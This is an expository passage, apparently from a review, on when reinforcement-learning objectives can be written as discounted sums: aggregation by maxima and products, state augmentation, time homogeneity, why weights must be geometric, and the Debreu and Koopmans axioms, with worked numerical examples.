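Maximising a product of positive factors gives the same plan as maximising the sum of their logarithms when there is no chance involved, but the plans can differ when outcomes are random. Suppose an investor can multiply her wealth by 1.1 for certain, or by 2 or 0.4 at even odds. The gamble's expected factor is 1.2, so she takes it if she maximises expected wealth. Its expected logarithm is about −0.11, compared with 0.10 for the safe option, so she refuses it if she maximises the expected sum of logarithms. The product has its own recursion, which does not depend on the one for the sum. Exponential utility also has a recursion, because the exponential of a total reward is a product of exponentials.

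### Maxima

A drug developer who tests many compounds may care only about the best one. Without chance, the largest reward of a trajectory has a simple recursion:

V_n(s) = max_a max{ r(s, a), V_{n−1}(s′) }.

Furukawa and Iwamoto solve a problem of this type with three states, three actions and a hundred steps. The highest reward is 18, for a move from state 2 to state 3. The agent can reach state 2 from state 1 in one step, but can only go to state 1 from state 3. The values of the three states are 10, 18 and 10 with one step left, 18, 18 and 10 with two steps left, and 18 everywhere with three or more.

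Furukawa and Iwamoto restrict maximum and minimum objectives to problems without chance. Suppose the first step earns 5, and in the second step a fair coin decides between 0 and 10. The largest reward is 5 or 10 with equal probability, so its expectation is 7.5. But the second step's expected reward before the toss is 5, so the recursion gives max(5, 5) = 5. The error arises because the toss is still unresolved in the next state, so the recursion averages 0 and 10 before comparing them with 5. If the coin had landed before the second step and the state included the result, the recursion would average max(5, 0) and max(5, 10) and give the correct value of 7.5.

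The error can change the decision. Suppose the agent can choose in the second step between this coin and a sure 6. If it has already earned 5, the coin is better because it gives an expected maximum of 7.5, compared with 6 for the sure reward. If it has earned nothing, the coin gives only 5, so the sure reward is better. An agent whose best reward so far is m, with m below 10, should take the coin whenever m is greater than 2. Past rewards would add the same constant to both options if the objective were a sum, but with a maximum they can affect which option is better, so no rule based only on the current options can be right in every case.

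The simple recursion for a maximum fails when the agent takes expectations, but it is valid if the agent judges every gamble by its worst possible outcome. This is because the worst case of max(5, Y) is max(5, worst case of Y). In the example, both sides equal 5.

*Recursive Reward Aggregation* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that a 2006 reinforcement learning method for maximising the expected largest reward made this mistake by exchanging the expectation and the maximum, so that it in effect maximised the largest expected reward. Later methods corrected this by adding variables to the state.

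### Starting from the recursion

Instead of choosing a score for trajectories and then looking for a recursion, one can choose the recursion first. Van Hasselt and colleagues study equations of the form

v(s) = E[ f(R, v(S′)) ],

where R is the next reward and S′ the next state. In their approach the equation defines the value. Under such a definition, the number 5 in the coin example is a perfectly good value, although it is not the expected largest reward.

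One of their rules replaces γv with a function that discounts large values more heavily. A simple example is f(r, v) = r + √(v + 1) − 1 for non-negative v. A reward of 10 in every period is then worth about 12.7, and a reward of 1000 in every period is worth about 1031, only slightly more than a single reward. Ordinary discounting with γ = 0.5 gives 20 and 2000. The slope of the new function in v is never above 0.5, so each application of the rule at least halves the distance between any two guesses of the value, and the equation has exactly one solution.

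In economics, an aggregator is a function that combines the present action with the future payoff. Bich, Drugeon and Morhaim (2015), in *On Aggregators and Dynamic Programming*, start from preferences over pairs of a present action and a future payoff, which they regard as more realistic and easier to test than preferences over infinite sequences of actions. Their aggregators never decrease when the future payoff rises, but they need not be sums.

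Monotonicity alone does not guarantee a unique value. Bich and colleagues give the example A(z, v) = √v − z² for non-negative v. If the agent chooses z = 0 forever, the equation becomes v = √v, which has the solutions 0 and 1. Working backwards from a final payoff of 0 gives 0 at every horizon, while any positive final payoff gives values that approach 1 as the horizon grows. The contraction argument does not apply because the slope of √v grows without bound near 0. Bich and colleagues also show that two natural ways of extending an aggregator to an infinite horizon can rank the same sequences differently. Anyone who starts from the recursion therefore has to specify which objective it represents.

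### Recursions with several numbers

Updating the average of a list of rewards with a new reward requires the length of the list as well as the current average. Tang and colleagues therefore allow the recursion to carry several numbers. Their scheme consists of initial values for these numbers, a rule for updating them with each new reward, and a final calculation. For the mean, the numbers are the count and the sum, and the final calculation divides the sum by the count. The variance also requires the sum of squared rewards. The scheme excludes scores such as the median reward of a trajectory, which cannot be computed exactly in a single pass with a fixed amount of memory.

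The choice of aggregation strongly affected behaviour in their experiments. In a simulated moon landing, an agent trained on the discounted maximum used aggressive thrust and risked hard landings, while an agent trained on the minimum descended cautiously. An agent trained on the discounted sum minus the variance stayed in the air until the attempt ended. Landing produces a large positive reward and crashing a large negative one, and either would have increased the variance.

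In a further experiment, the agent repeatedly divided a portfolio among eleven sector indices of the S&P 500, using market data from 2006 to 2021. The score was the Sharpe ratio, here the mean return divided by the standard deviation of returns. Tang and colleagues modified PPO, a standard learning algorithm that improves a policy gradually with the help of estimated values, to estimate the components of this ratio recursively. They compared it with two methods that keep the ordinary sum but change the rewards. One rewards each step with an approximation of its effect on the ratio, and the other with the difference between consecutive scores. Over five training runs with different random seeds, the mean Sharpe ratio in the test period was 1.12 ± 0.92 (standard deviation) for the recursive method, 0.48 ± 0.79 for the method based on differences and 0.29 ± 1.22 for the approximation. The recursive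 method's leads over the other two are only about 1.2 times their standard errors, so five runs are too few to rule out chance.

This approach also has a theoretical limit, because a recursion that correctly evaluates a given policy need not lead to the best one. Suppose the objective is the mean reward per step. The first step earns 10, and the agent can then earn either 6 once or 7 four times before stopping. From the second step, the longer continuation has the higher mean, 7 against 6. Over the whole trajectory, the shorter one does, 8 against 7.6. Tang and colleagues define an optimal policy as one that is at least as good as every other from every state, and no policy in this example meets that definition. They also acknowledge that when outcomes are random, the expected score can differ from the score of the expected rewards, and they leave a full treatment to later work.

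### Adding a summary of the past to the state

The alternative is to keep the ordinary Bellman equation and change the state. Suppose an agent first receives 10 or 0 with equal probability. It then chooses between a sure 5 and an even gamble on 15 or 0, and it wins if its total is at least 15.

After a payment of 10, the sure 5 wins with certainty, while the gamble wins only half the time. After a payment of 0, the sure 5 always loses, and the gamble again wins half the time. An agent that knows its total therefore takes the 5 in the first case and gambles in the second. Its chance of winning is

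0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75.

An agent that does not know its total has to treat both cases alike. If it always takes the 5, it wins exactly when the first coin pays 10, and if it always gambles, it wins exactly when the gamble pays 15. Either way it wins with probability 0.5, and choosing at random between the two does not help. An agent that maximised its expected total would also win only half the time, because it would always gamble for an expected 7.5 instead of taking the 5.

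To find the better policy by backward induction, let c be the total so far and use the pair (s, c) as the state. If u(c) is the utility of a final total c, the equations are

V_0(s, c) = u(c),

V_n(s, c) = max_a Σ P(s′ | s, a) V_{n−1}(s′, c + r),

where r is the reward of the step and may depend on s, a and s′. In the example, u(c) is 1 if c is at least 15 and 0 otherwise. This gives values of 1 and 0.5 after payments of 10 and 0, and 0.75 at the start.

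The objective is additive in the enlarged state, because every reward is 0 except the last, which is u(c). The original payments now only move the agent from one total to another, so they are part of the dynamics. Furukawa and Iwamoto therefore list objectives that depend only on the final state as a special case of additive ones.

Different objectives require different summaries. For the expected largest reward, one stores the largest reward so far, and for the mean, the number of rewards and their sum. A clock is enough when only the date matters. For a task with stages, one can use a reward machine, a small automaton that records how far the agent has got. If a robot has to collect a parcel and then deliver it, the automaton has one state before collection, one between collection and delivery, and one after. Being at the door earns the robot a reward only in the middle state. Rosas and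 colleagues interpret reward machines as restoring their condition on returns by enlarging the state.

The recursions of Tang and colleagues cannot always replace an enlarged state that records the past. They keep the state small by summarising future rewards, but in the target example the best action depends on a payment the agent has already received. No summary of future rewards contains that information, and a policy that does not use it wins at most half the time.

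### The cost of larger states

Suppose the owner of the machine that earns 10, 4 or 0 in each period cares about reaching a certain total after twenty periods. The state must then include the total so far. Possible totals are even numbers from 0 to 200, so there are at most 101 of them, and combining them with the machine's two conditions gives at most 202 states. Backward induction takes about 101 times as much work, rather than 101 squared times as much, because the present total and the reward determine the next total. Directly solving a full system of linear equations, which takes time proportional to the cube of the number of states, would take about a million times as long as with the original two states.

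The owner often doesn't need to track the exact total. If the owner only wants to reach 100, all totals of 100 or more are equivalent, and 51 values are enough. In general, two histories can share a summary if they lead to the same predictions and the same ranking of everything the agent might do next. But if the owner must track both the full total and a second quantity with 101 possible values, such as energy use, there are 101² = 10,201 combinations for each condition of the machine.

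Discounted totals can take even more values. With γ = 0.5 and a reward of 0 or 1 in each step, every sequence of rewards has a different discounted total. After twenty steps there are 2^20 possible totals, about a million, and storing the exact total is equivalent to storing the whole sequence of rewards. One then has to round the total and accept some error.

With the larger state, a learning agent needs more experience as well as more computation. If it treats each pair of machine condition and total separately, it can't apply what it learns about a worn machine at a total of 60 to a worn machine at 62. With the same number of trials, it sees each of the 202 states about a hundredth as often, on average, as it saw each of the original two. It can generalise across similar totals, but this is risky near a target, where a difference of 2 may decide whether the agent should gamble. Alternatively,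 it can learn the whole distribution of future returns instead of its expectation, as distributional methods do, but it still needs some record of the past if its choices depend on it.

### Rewards that depend on the whole history

At the extreme, the state contains everything that has happened. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, point out that any objective that satisfies the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms then becomes a sum. If h is the history so far and t the next transition, they define the reward as

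r(t; h) = u(h·t) − u(h),

where h·t is the history with t added at the end. Each reward is the change in utility that the transition brings about. When one adds the rewards of a trajectory, all intermediate utilities cancel, and what remains is the utility of the whole trajectory minus the utility of the empty history. The second term is the same for every policy, so an agent that maximises the expected sum also maximises expected utility.

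When the objective is the largest reward, this construction gives 5 for the first step of the earlier example. The second step earns 0 if the coin pays nothing and 5 if it pays 10, because the maximum rises from 5 to 10. The expected sum is 5 + 2.5 = 7.5, which equals the expected maximum. When the objective is the longest run of heads in a series of tosses, the reward is 1 whenever the current run sets a new record. In the series heads, heads, tails, heads, heads, heads, the first, second and last tosses each earn 1, for a total of 3. In the portfolio experiment, the comparison method that rewarded differences between consecutive scores uses the same idea.

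If only complete trajectories of a fixed length count as outcomes, unfinished ones can have any utilities, because these cancel in the sum of rewards. Setting them all to 0 puts the whole score in the last step's reward. The same objective therefore has many different sets of history-dependent rewards, and the reward for a single step does not measure how good that step was. For an infinite trajectory, the utilities of its successively longer initial segments must also converge to the utility of the whole trajectory for the sum to represent it.

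Bowling and colleagues call this way of satisfying the reward hypothesis trivial. In general, the agent cannot calculate such a reward from what it currently observes, and an outside observer would need a complete memory of the history to supply it, which a bounded observer may not have. The Bellman equation still holds, with histories in place of states, but each history occurs at only one point in the tree of possible histories, so a calculation for one saves no work for any other. The workshop's table of four rewards now needs a separate entry for each step of each history. Bowling and colleagues need a further axiom to obtain rewards that depend only on the latest transition.

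Calling an objective additive is therefore informative only if one also says what each step's reward may depend on. Even the diner who wants fish after meat and meat after fish has an additive objective if the state at dinner includes what was served at lunch, because dinner can then earn a reward of 1 for changing the dish.

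## What a sum assumes about time

A step's reward may depend on its date, so adding up rewards does not require treating all dates alike. A farmer can score the same crate of apples at 10 in March and at 6 in October, and the year's score is still a sum. Conversely, treating all dates alike does not by itself imply that rewards add up. Each assumption implies the other only with an extra premise, and one of these premises yields the discount factor.

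### Four things that can stay the same

Time can be homogeneous in four respects:

- Dynamics: the transition probabilities are the same at every date. A machine that wears out faster in winter violates this.
- Reward rule: the same action in the same state earns the same reward at every date. Seasonal prices violate this.
- Weighting: each further step of delay multiplies the weight of a reward by the same factor. The weights 1, 0.5 and 0.8 violate this.
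- Horizon: the outlook for how many steps remain is the same at every date. A lease that expires on a known day violates this.

A problem can violate any one of these conditions and satisfy the other three. The finite-horizon machine, for example, violated only the condition on the horizon. In *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning*, Dewanto and Gallagher (2021) specify an environment by three components that do not change over time: the distribution of starting states, the transition probabilities and the reward function. These cover the dynamics and the reward rule, while the objective specifies the weighting and the horizon.

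The division between the reward rule and the weighting is partly a matter of convention, because only the product w_t r_t(s, a) affects the score. Suppose prices rise by 2% a year and an owner discounts by a factor of 0.95 a year. No trajectory's score changes if we instead hold prices constant and use a factor of 1.02 × 0.95 = 0.969. A fixed horizon is also equivalent to a weight of zero from some date onwards. *Non-stationary and Varying-discounting Markov Decision Processes for Reinforcement Learning* (Chen and Allen, 2025) uses this equivalence to fit finite-horizon problems into an infinite-horizon framework.

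### One value function per date

Let the rewards, the transition probabilities and the weights all vary with the date. Write V_t(s) for the best expected contribution of all steps from date t onwards, measured in units of the starting date. (The subscript is now the date, not the number of steps left.) The derivation of the Bellman equation still works, because one can split off the first term of a sum whether or not the other terms follow the same rule:

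V_t(s) = max_a { w_t r_t(s, a) + Σ P_t(s′ | s, a) V_{t+1}(s′) }.

The difference is that V_t and V_{t+1} are now different functions. Take the machine that earns 10 when good and 4 when worn, and suppose that the owner plans for three dates with the weights 1, 0.5 and 0.8. Backward induction gives:

| Date | Weight | Good: run | Worn: run | Worn: replace | Values (good, worn) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
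| 2 | 0.8 | 8 | 3.2 | 0 | (8, 3.2) |
| 1 | 0.5 | 5 + 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 3.2 = 10.6 | 2 + 3.2 = 5.2 | 0 + 8 = 8 | (10.6, 8) |
| 0 | 1 | 10 + 0.5 × 10.6 + 0.5 × 8 = 19.3 | 4 + 8 = 12 | 0 + 10.6 = 10.6 | (19.3, 12) |

The owner should run a worn machine at date 0, replace it at date 1, and run it at date 2. Replacing it at date 0 would lose 4 at full weight and gain only 10.6 − 8 = 2.6 later. A rule based only on the machine's condition cannot produce this pattern.

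Suppose that time is homogeneous in all four respects, with weights γ^t, where γ < 1, and no last date. The problem that starts at date t is the original problem with every weight multiplied by γ^t, so V_t(s) = γ^t V(s) for a single function V. Substituting this into the equation and dividing by γ^t gives the Bellman equation for endless problems, which does not depend on the date. An action that is best in a state at one date is therefore best in that state at every date, so a stationary policy is enough.

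Chen and Allen prove a more general version of both results. They let the discount factor for the next step depend on the date and the transition, and they allow some factors above 1, like the 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 in the example. They assume that rewards are bounded, that the accumulated factors have a bounded sum along every trajectory, and that the product of the largest possible factors tends to zero. A Bellman equation then holds at every date, and some optimal policy involves no randomisation. If the rewards, dynamics and factors do not depend on the date, and every factor is below 1, the optimal values are the same at every date. One can then take the rule that an optimal policy uses at any single date and use it forever.

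Without homogeneity, an endless problem also lacks the fixed-point equation used to solve it. Chen and Allen choose a distant cut-off date, set all values to zero there, and work backwards. The values near the cut-off are wrong, but the error at any given date vanishes as the cut-off moves further away. They also tested learning programs in a small grid world whose rules change over time. Ordinary Q-learning, which stores one value for each pair of state and action, failed to find the optimal path, but versions that store a separate value for each date found it.

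### The clock as part of the state

Including the date in the state restores a single value function. The pair (t, s) follows a fixed rule, since t always increases by 1 and everything else depends only on the pair. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli et al., 2017) describes a problem with a time limit of T steps as a stack of T time-independent problems, in which each action moves the agent to the next problem in the stack. Elapsed time is enough if the limit is always the same, but if the limit varies, the state must include the time remaining.

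A simple example has two states. In state A, the agent can stay and earn nothing, or jump to state B and earn 1. State B has no exit, and the agent loses 1 for each step it spends there. With a limit of ten steps, an agent that knows how many steps remain stays in A for nine steps, jumps on the last, and earns 1. If it jumped on the first step, it would earn 1 and then lose 9. An agent that doesn't know how many steps remain can do no better than stay in A for all ten steps, because it can't tell the last step from the others.

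The state should include the remaining time only if the time limit is part of the problem. Pardo and colleagues trained agents to control a simulated one-legged robot that hops forward. Agents that knew the remaining time learned to throw the robot forward at the end to gain distance. This is a good policy if only the distance within the limit counts, but the robot would fall over if the run continued. If the limit exists only to make training convenient, the learner should count the estimated value of the final state instead of treating the cut-off as the end. An agent trained this way on runs of 200 steps learned to keep hopping for at least a million steps.

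Adding a clock to the state multiplies the number of table entries by the number of dates. Each pair (t, s) occurs at most once in a trajectory, so a "stationary" policy on the larger state is the same as a date-dependent policy on the original state. A clock that repeats is much more useful. If prices depend only on the season, a clock with four values makes an endless problem homogeneous, and the agent can reuse every spring what it knows about a worn machine in that season.

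The discount factor can also depend on a state variable other than a clock. In *Dynamic Programming with State-Dependent Discounting*, Stachurski and Zhang (2019) study agents whose discount factor depends on an outside state, such as the condition of the economy, that follows a fixed random rule. Under standard continuity conditions, exactly one value function solves the Bellman equation if, for some n, the expected product of n successive discount factors is below 1 from every starting state. For example, if the factor alternates between 1.02 and 0.9, the product over two steps is 0.918, so the condition holds even though every second factor exceeds 1. The rule that generates the weights along a trajectory is the same at every date, although the weights themselves are not geometric.

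### Why the weights must be geometric

Suppose an additive objective scores a stream of rewards r_0, r_1, r_2, … by

w_0r_0 + w_1r_1 + w_2r_2 + …

and suppose a delay must not change rankings. That is, if one future is better than another, it must still be better when both come one step later, behind the same first step. (This is the stationarity postulate that Koopmans used.) The weights must then be geometric.

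If w_0 is positive, all the weights are. Two streams that differ only at date 0 then have a strict ranking. Delaying both by one period makes them differ only at date 1, so w_1 must be positive to preserve the ranking. The same argument applies to w_2 and so on.

Next, compare an extra reward of a at date t with an extra reward of b at date t + 1, and choose a and b so that the two are exactly equally good:

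w_t a = w_{t+1} b.

After a delay of one step, they must still be equally good:

w_{t+1} a = w_{t+2} b.

Dividing the second equation by the first gives w_{t+1}/w_t = w_{t+2}/w_{t+1}. This holds for every t, so all the ratios equal a common value γ. Then w_{t+1} = γw_t, and w_t = γ^t if w_0 = 1. Conversely, with these weights, delaying two futures by one step multiplies the difference between their values by γ. Since γ is positive, their ranking doesn't change.

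Suppose the rewards at three successive steps have weights 1, 0.5 and 0.8. A reward of 6 at the first step then beats a reward of 10 at the second, by 6 to 5. If both rewards are delayed by one step, their weighted values become 3 and 8, and the ranking is reversed. This objective is additive but not homogeneous, so additivity alone does not imply that dates are alike.

The proof needs at least three dates, because two dates give only one ratio of weights. It also needs enough different rewards to create an exact tie. Suppose the only possible rewards are 0 and 1, and the weights are 1, 0.5 and 0.2. The order from best to worst is (1, 1), (1, 0), (0, 1), (0, 0) in both the first two positions and the last two. Delaying the rewards by one date therefore leaves every ranking unchanged, even though the weights are not geometric.

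In *A simple framework for the axiomatization of exponential and quasi-hyperbolic discounting*, Anchugina (2015) obtains the necessary ties by letting the outcome at each date be a lottery. Her proof uses the uniqueness, up to scale, of the weights in such a representation. In a finite stream, stationarity means that moving a common outcome from the end to the beginning does not change the ranking. The weights w_0, …, w_{n−2} and the weights w_1, …, w_{n−1} therefore represent the same preferences, so the second list must be γ times the first. If each date has its own scoring function f_t, uniqueness similarly gives f_{t+1} = γf_t plus a constant, provided outcomes vary continuously. In that case, the reward rule has to be homogeneous too.

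The conditions so far allow γ to be 1 or more. For a finite stream, γ = 1.1 satisfies all of them and describes an agent that prefers to get the best outcomes last. Anchugina rules this out with a separate axiom of impatience, which requires the agent to prefer the better of two outcomes first when they occupy the first two dates. In an endless stream with a constant positive reward, the sum converges only if γ < 1.

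*Decision theory and the "almost implies near" phenomenon* (2025) shows that an agent who only nearly satisfies stationarity must still have exactly geometric weights, γ^t, if its discount function strictly decreases and tends to zero. The paper relaxes stationarity by letting the amounts in a comparison shift somewhat after a delay, with more leeway for near dates than for distant ones.

In continuous time, let D(t) be the weight of a reward after a delay of t, with D(0) = 1. Suppose a reward of a now is exactly as good as a reward of b after a delay of t, so that a = D(t)b. If both come s later, they must still be equally good, so D(s)a = D(s + t)b. Substituting for a and dividing by b gives

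D(s + t) = D(s)D(t).

The logarithm L = ln D therefore satisfies L(s + t) = L(s) + L(t). This gives L(2) = 2L(1), L(1/2) = L(1)/2, and in general L(q) = qL(1) for every fraction q. If D never increases, neither does L, so L(t) lies between the values of L at fractions just below and just above t. Hence L(t) = tL(1) for all t, and D(t) = e^{−ρt} with ρ = −ln D(1). Some regularity condition of this kind is necessary, because the additive equation for L also has discontinuous solutions.

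Without the requirement about delays, additivity in continuous time puts few restrictions on the discount function. Harvey and Østerdal (2011), in *Discounting Models for Outcomes over Continuous Time*, give conditions under which an integral of a(t)v(x(t)) represents preferences, where v scores the outcome at an instant and a(t) is its weight. The main condition for additivity is that if two streams are the same during an interval, what happens in that interval does not affect which stream is better. The function a(t) must then be positive and never increasing, but it need not be exponential. Harvey and Østerdal mention that public policy studies could use a function that falls more slowly than an exponential one, giving the distant future more weight.

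### Moving the future and moving the agent

If the agent judges its options again at each date, rather than only from the starting date, its choices can depend on whether the weights belong to calendar dates or to delays. Suppose the agent can have 10 tomorrow or 8 the day after. With the weights 1 for today, 0.5 for tomorrow and 0.8 for the day after, it plans today to wait, because 6.4 is more than 5. If the weights belong to calendar dates, tomorrow's comparison is again 5 against 6.4, and the agent carries out its plan. If the weights belong to delays, tomorrow's comparison is 10 against 4, and the agent takes the 10.

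In *Time Consistent Discounting*, Lattimore and Hutter (2011) let the agent use a different list of reward weights at each age. They prove that the agent sticks to its plans in every environment if and only if each later list is proportional to the original over the remaining dates. An agent with a fixed lifetime gives every reward a weight of 1 until a certain date and 0 afterwards, so it meets this condition. Its objective is additive and its plans are time-consistent, but time is not homogeneous for it, because the end of its lifetime keeps getting closer.

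If the weights depend only on the delay, the list w_1, w_2, … must be proportional to w_0, w_1, …, which again leads to geometric weights. An agent that always looks the same number of steps ahead violates this condition, and Lattimore and Hutter give an example in which such an agent never collects any reward. At each step, the agent can move on or collect a reward, but it can collect only once. The reward rises from 1/2 to 2/3 to 3/4 and so on. An agent that counts only the current step and the next one moves on from the first step, planning to collect 2/3 at the second. At the second step, it could get 3/4 by waiting, so it moves on again, and the same happens at every later step. An agent with γ = 0.9 compares discounted values of 0.5, 0.6, 0.6075 and 0.583 for the first four steps, plans to collect the reward at the third step, and does so.

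### When a delay must change nothing

Geometric weights preserve rankings after a delay, but each segment of a trajectory still contributes less the later it comes. A stricter requirement is that delaying a segment must not change its contribution. A single step with reward r contributes w_t r at date t and w_{t+1} r one step later. If these are equal for some nonzero r, then w_{t+1} = w_t, so γ = 1 and the objective is the plain sum.

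One can also state this for whole segments. Suppose the first segment has k steps and the second can follow it. With geometric weights,

u(first·second) = u(first) + γ^k u(second),

where u counts each segment from its own beginning and gives 0 to an empty segment. When γ = 1, this becomes

u(first·second) = u(first) + u(second).

This equation in turn implies the plain sum. If we cut a trajectory into single steps and apply the equation repeatedly, the trajectory's utility is the total of the steps' utilities, with no dates or weights. The equation assumes that the segments do not interact, since it adds their utilities, and that the second segment's position does not matter, since it uses the same u for both.

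### Homogeneous but not additive

A theatre company depends on funding for each new season. If it earns at least 10 in a season, its chance of funding for another is 0.9. Otherwise the chance is 0.5. If the company plans to earn x in its next season, its expected total earnings are

U = x + b(x)·U(rest),

where b(x) is 0.9 or 0.5 and U(rest) is the expected total from the following seasons if they take place. The same rule applies in every season. Putting the same season in front of two plans multiplies both by the same positive b(x) and adds the same x, so the ranking of the plans survives a delay. The objective is homogeneous in this sense.

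But it is not additive over the planned seasons. Suppose the company compares earning 10 and then 0 with earning 9 and then 4. If a third season would earn nothing, the totals are 10 and 9 + 0.5 × 4 = 11, so the second plan is better. If the third season would earn 10 under either plan, the totals are 10 + 0.9 × 0.5 × 10 = 14.5 and 11 + 0.5 × 0.5 × 10 = 13.5, so the first plan is better. A sum of separate scores for each season cannot produce this reversal, even if the scoring rule differs by season, because the third season would add the same amount to both plans.

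Economists use a similar form for households. Stachurski and Zhang mention Uzawa preferences, which are common in models of open economies and make the discount factor depend on consumption. Standard dynamic programming applies as long as the discount factors stay below 1. For the theatre, additivity can be restored by including in the state whether the company still has funding. The objective is then the expected sum of actual earnings.

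Both the theatre's objective and the discounted sum have the form

u(first·second) = u(first) + c(first)·u(second),

with c positive. Shakerinava and Rayanbakhsh arrive at the single-step version, with a reward and a multiplier for each transition. Rankings survive a delay whatever c is. The weights are the same for all trajectories only if c depends on nothing but the length of the first segment. Since the factors for successive segments multiply, a segment of k steps then has c = γ^k. And a delay leaves contributions unchanged only if c = 1.

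For objectives of this form, additivity and homogeneity are therefore equivalent if "additive" means a plain sum and "homogeneous" means that a delay leaves every contribution unchanged. If "homogeneous" means only that a delay preserves rankings, an objective can be homogeneous without being additive, as the theatre example shows. If the weights may depend on the date, an additive objective need not be homogeneous in either sense. But if it is homogeneous in either sense, its weights must be geometric, given enough dates and rewards.

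### Order, step length and the chance of ending

The plain sum ignores the order of rewards. Earning 1, 2 and 9 is as good as earning 9, 2 and 1, so a career that goes from poverty to wealth scores the same as the reverse. Discounting with γ = 0.9 changes the totals to 10.09 for the rising sequence and 11.61 for the falling one. In general, receiving a and then b is better than receiving b and then a by (1 − γ)(a − b). A discounted sum can therefore favour early rewards, but not improvement for its own sake. The order of actions still matters under a plain sum if it changes the rewards, as when replacing a machine early makes later periods more profitable.

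A discount factor has no meaning without the length of a step. A factor of 0.9 a year is equivalent to 0.9^{1/12}, or about 0.991, a month. A planner who switches from yearly to monthly steps and keeps 0.9 is discounting by 0.9^12, or about 0.28, a year. For steps of length δ, *Making Deep Q-learning methods robust to time discretization* (2019) replaces γ with γ^δ and multiplies the rewards by δ, treating them as rates per unit of time.

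Even with these corrections, the total changes slightly. With a discount factor of 0.9 a year, a payment of 12 at the start of every year is worth 120, while a payment of 1 at the start of every month is worth about 114.4, because most of the money arrives later in the year. *An Idiosyncrasy of Time-discretization in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) identifies a related mismatch, in which the usual formula gives the first reward full weight even if it arrives at the end of the first step. Multiplying the whole return by the discount factor for one step corrects this. If all steps have the same length, this correction changes no ranking, but it can matter if their length varies.

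Discounting also has an interpretation in terms of risk. Suppose that after every step the process ends with probability 1 − γ, whatever has happened so far. Step 0 certainly takes place, step 1 takes place with probability γ, and step t with probability γ^t. The expected plain sum is therefore

E[r_0] + γE[r_1] + γ²E[r_2] + …,

which is the expected discounted sum. If the process already has a probability q of ending at some step, Shakerinava and Rayanbakhsh note that raising it to 1 − γ(1 − q) has the same effect as discounting. With γ = 0.9, a chance of 0.2 becomes 0.28.

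With γ = 0.9, the process lasts ten steps on average. If it has already lasted ten steps, the average remaining time is still ten steps, and the same is true at every date, even though the process is certain to end eventually. This interpretation gives engineers a way to choose γ. *Economic Model Predictive Control as a Solution to Markov Decision Processes* (2024) considers a plant with hourly steps and a 70% chance of lasting 20 years. That is about 175,200 steps, so γ is about 0.999998.

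The chance of ending at each step has to be known as well as constant. Suppose the chance of continuing is the same at every step and is equally likely to be 0.9 or 0.5. The process survives one step with probability 0.7 and two steps with probability (0.81 + 0.25)/2 = 0.53. The ratio between successive weights rises from 0.7 to about 0.76, because surviving the first step is evidence that the chance of continuing is 0.9. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* (2022) shows that one kind of uncertainty about a constant termination rate leads to hyperbolic discounting.

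Dewanto and Gallagher point out that a constant γ may also be inaccurate if termination depends on states or actions, as it does for the theatre. It then matters why the agent discounts. For example, an owner who discounts next year's earnings because the workshop might burn down has a reason to pay for sprinklers that an owner who simply cares less about next year does not, even if both use the same γ for every other decision.

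## Deriving the discounted sum from preferences over streams

Economists often start from a person's ranking of consumption streams, which list what the person consumes at each date, and ask when a discounted sum represents that ranking. Every stream is certain until the last part of this section, so attitudes to risk don't affect the ranking.

### Debreu's theorem

A group of dates is separable if the ranking of what happens at those dates does not depend on what happens at the other dates, provided the other dates are the same in both options. Suppose there are finitely many dates, consumption can vary continuously at each, and it matters at three dates or more. If the ranking is complete, transitive and continuous, and every group of dates is separable, then a sum

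f_0(x_0) + f_1(x_1) + … + f_{T−1}(x_{T−1})

represents it, where x_t is consumption at date t. The economist Gérard Debreu proved this theorem in *Topological methods in cardinal utility theory* (1960, republished in 2013). The functions are unique apart from added constants and a common positive factor, and nothing in the theorem relates f_1 to f_0.

With only two dates, separability is almost empty. It requires only that the ranking of amounts at one date does not depend on the amount at the other, and anyone who always prefers more satisfies that. Gonzales (2013), in *Additive Utilities When Some Components Are Solvable And Others Are Not*, uses the example U(x, y) = x + y + min{x, y}. This function makes (4, 4) exactly as good as (10, 1), since both score 12, and (14, 1) exactly as good as (4, 8), since both score 16. If a sum f(x) + g(y) represented the same ranking, we would have

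f(4) + g(4) = f(10) + g(1) and f(14) + g(1) = f(4) + g(8).

Adding the equations and cancelling common terms leaves f(14) + g(4) = f(10) + g(8). But (14, 4) scores 22 and (10, 8) scores 26. For two dates, one must therefore separately require that ties combine in this way, which is called the Thomsen condition. It is named after G. Thomsen, who first proved the geometrical result about three families of parallel lines in a plane that underlies Debreu's theorem.

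With a third date, the condition follows from separability, because improvements at that date give a common measure for changes at the other two. Suppose raising x from 4 to 10 is worth exactly as much as some improvement m at the third date. Since (4, 4) and (10, 1) are equally good, raising y from 1 to 4 is also worth m. The pairs (14, 1) and (4, 8) are equally good too, and they remain so when m is added to both. The pair (14, 1) with m is as good as (14, 4), and (4, 8) with m is as good as (10, 8), so (14, 4) and (10, 8) must be equally good.

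This argument needs an improvement of exactly the right size at the third date. Gonzales shows that if the third component has only two levels, separability no longer implies the Thomsen condition. But if two components vary richly enough and have an additive utility, that utility extends to all the other components, however few levels they have. This is useful in medical decisions, where money and years of life vary continuously but states of health usually do not.

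### Koopmans's postulates

Debreu's theorem doesn't cover endless streams or explain where a discount factor comes from. When Paul Samuelson proposed the discounted sum in 1937, he called it "completely arbitrary" to assume that people maximise such a thing, as Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue (2002) recount in *Time Discounting and Time Preference*. Koopmans gave it a foundation in 1960 with postulates about the utility of an infinite stream. HET Website's *The Koopmans Axiomatization* lists five:

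- Continuity: streams that differ little have nearly the same utility. The distance between two streams is the largest gap at any date, so a tiny gain at every date forever is a small change, and a large gain at one remote date is a large change.
- Sensitivity: there is at least one stream whose utility changes if only the first date's consumption changes.
- No complementarity: the ranking of alternatives for the first date does not depend on the rest of the stream, and the ranking of alternatives for the rest does not depend on the first date.
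- Stationarity: as in the section on time, a delay behind the same first date does not change the ranking of two streams.
- Extremes: there is a best stream and a worst stream.

Sensitivity excludes the long-run average, which ignores what happens at any single date. In *Recursive Utility*, Becker and Boyd (2002) credit Koopmans with first observing that continuity contains a hidden assumption about myopia. For example, if streams counted as close whenever they agreed for a long enough initial period, continuity alone would make the distant future nearly irrelevant.

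### From a recursion to a sum

Write U for the utility of a whole stream and u for the score of one date's consumption. The five postulates give only

U(stream) = V(u(first), U(rest)),

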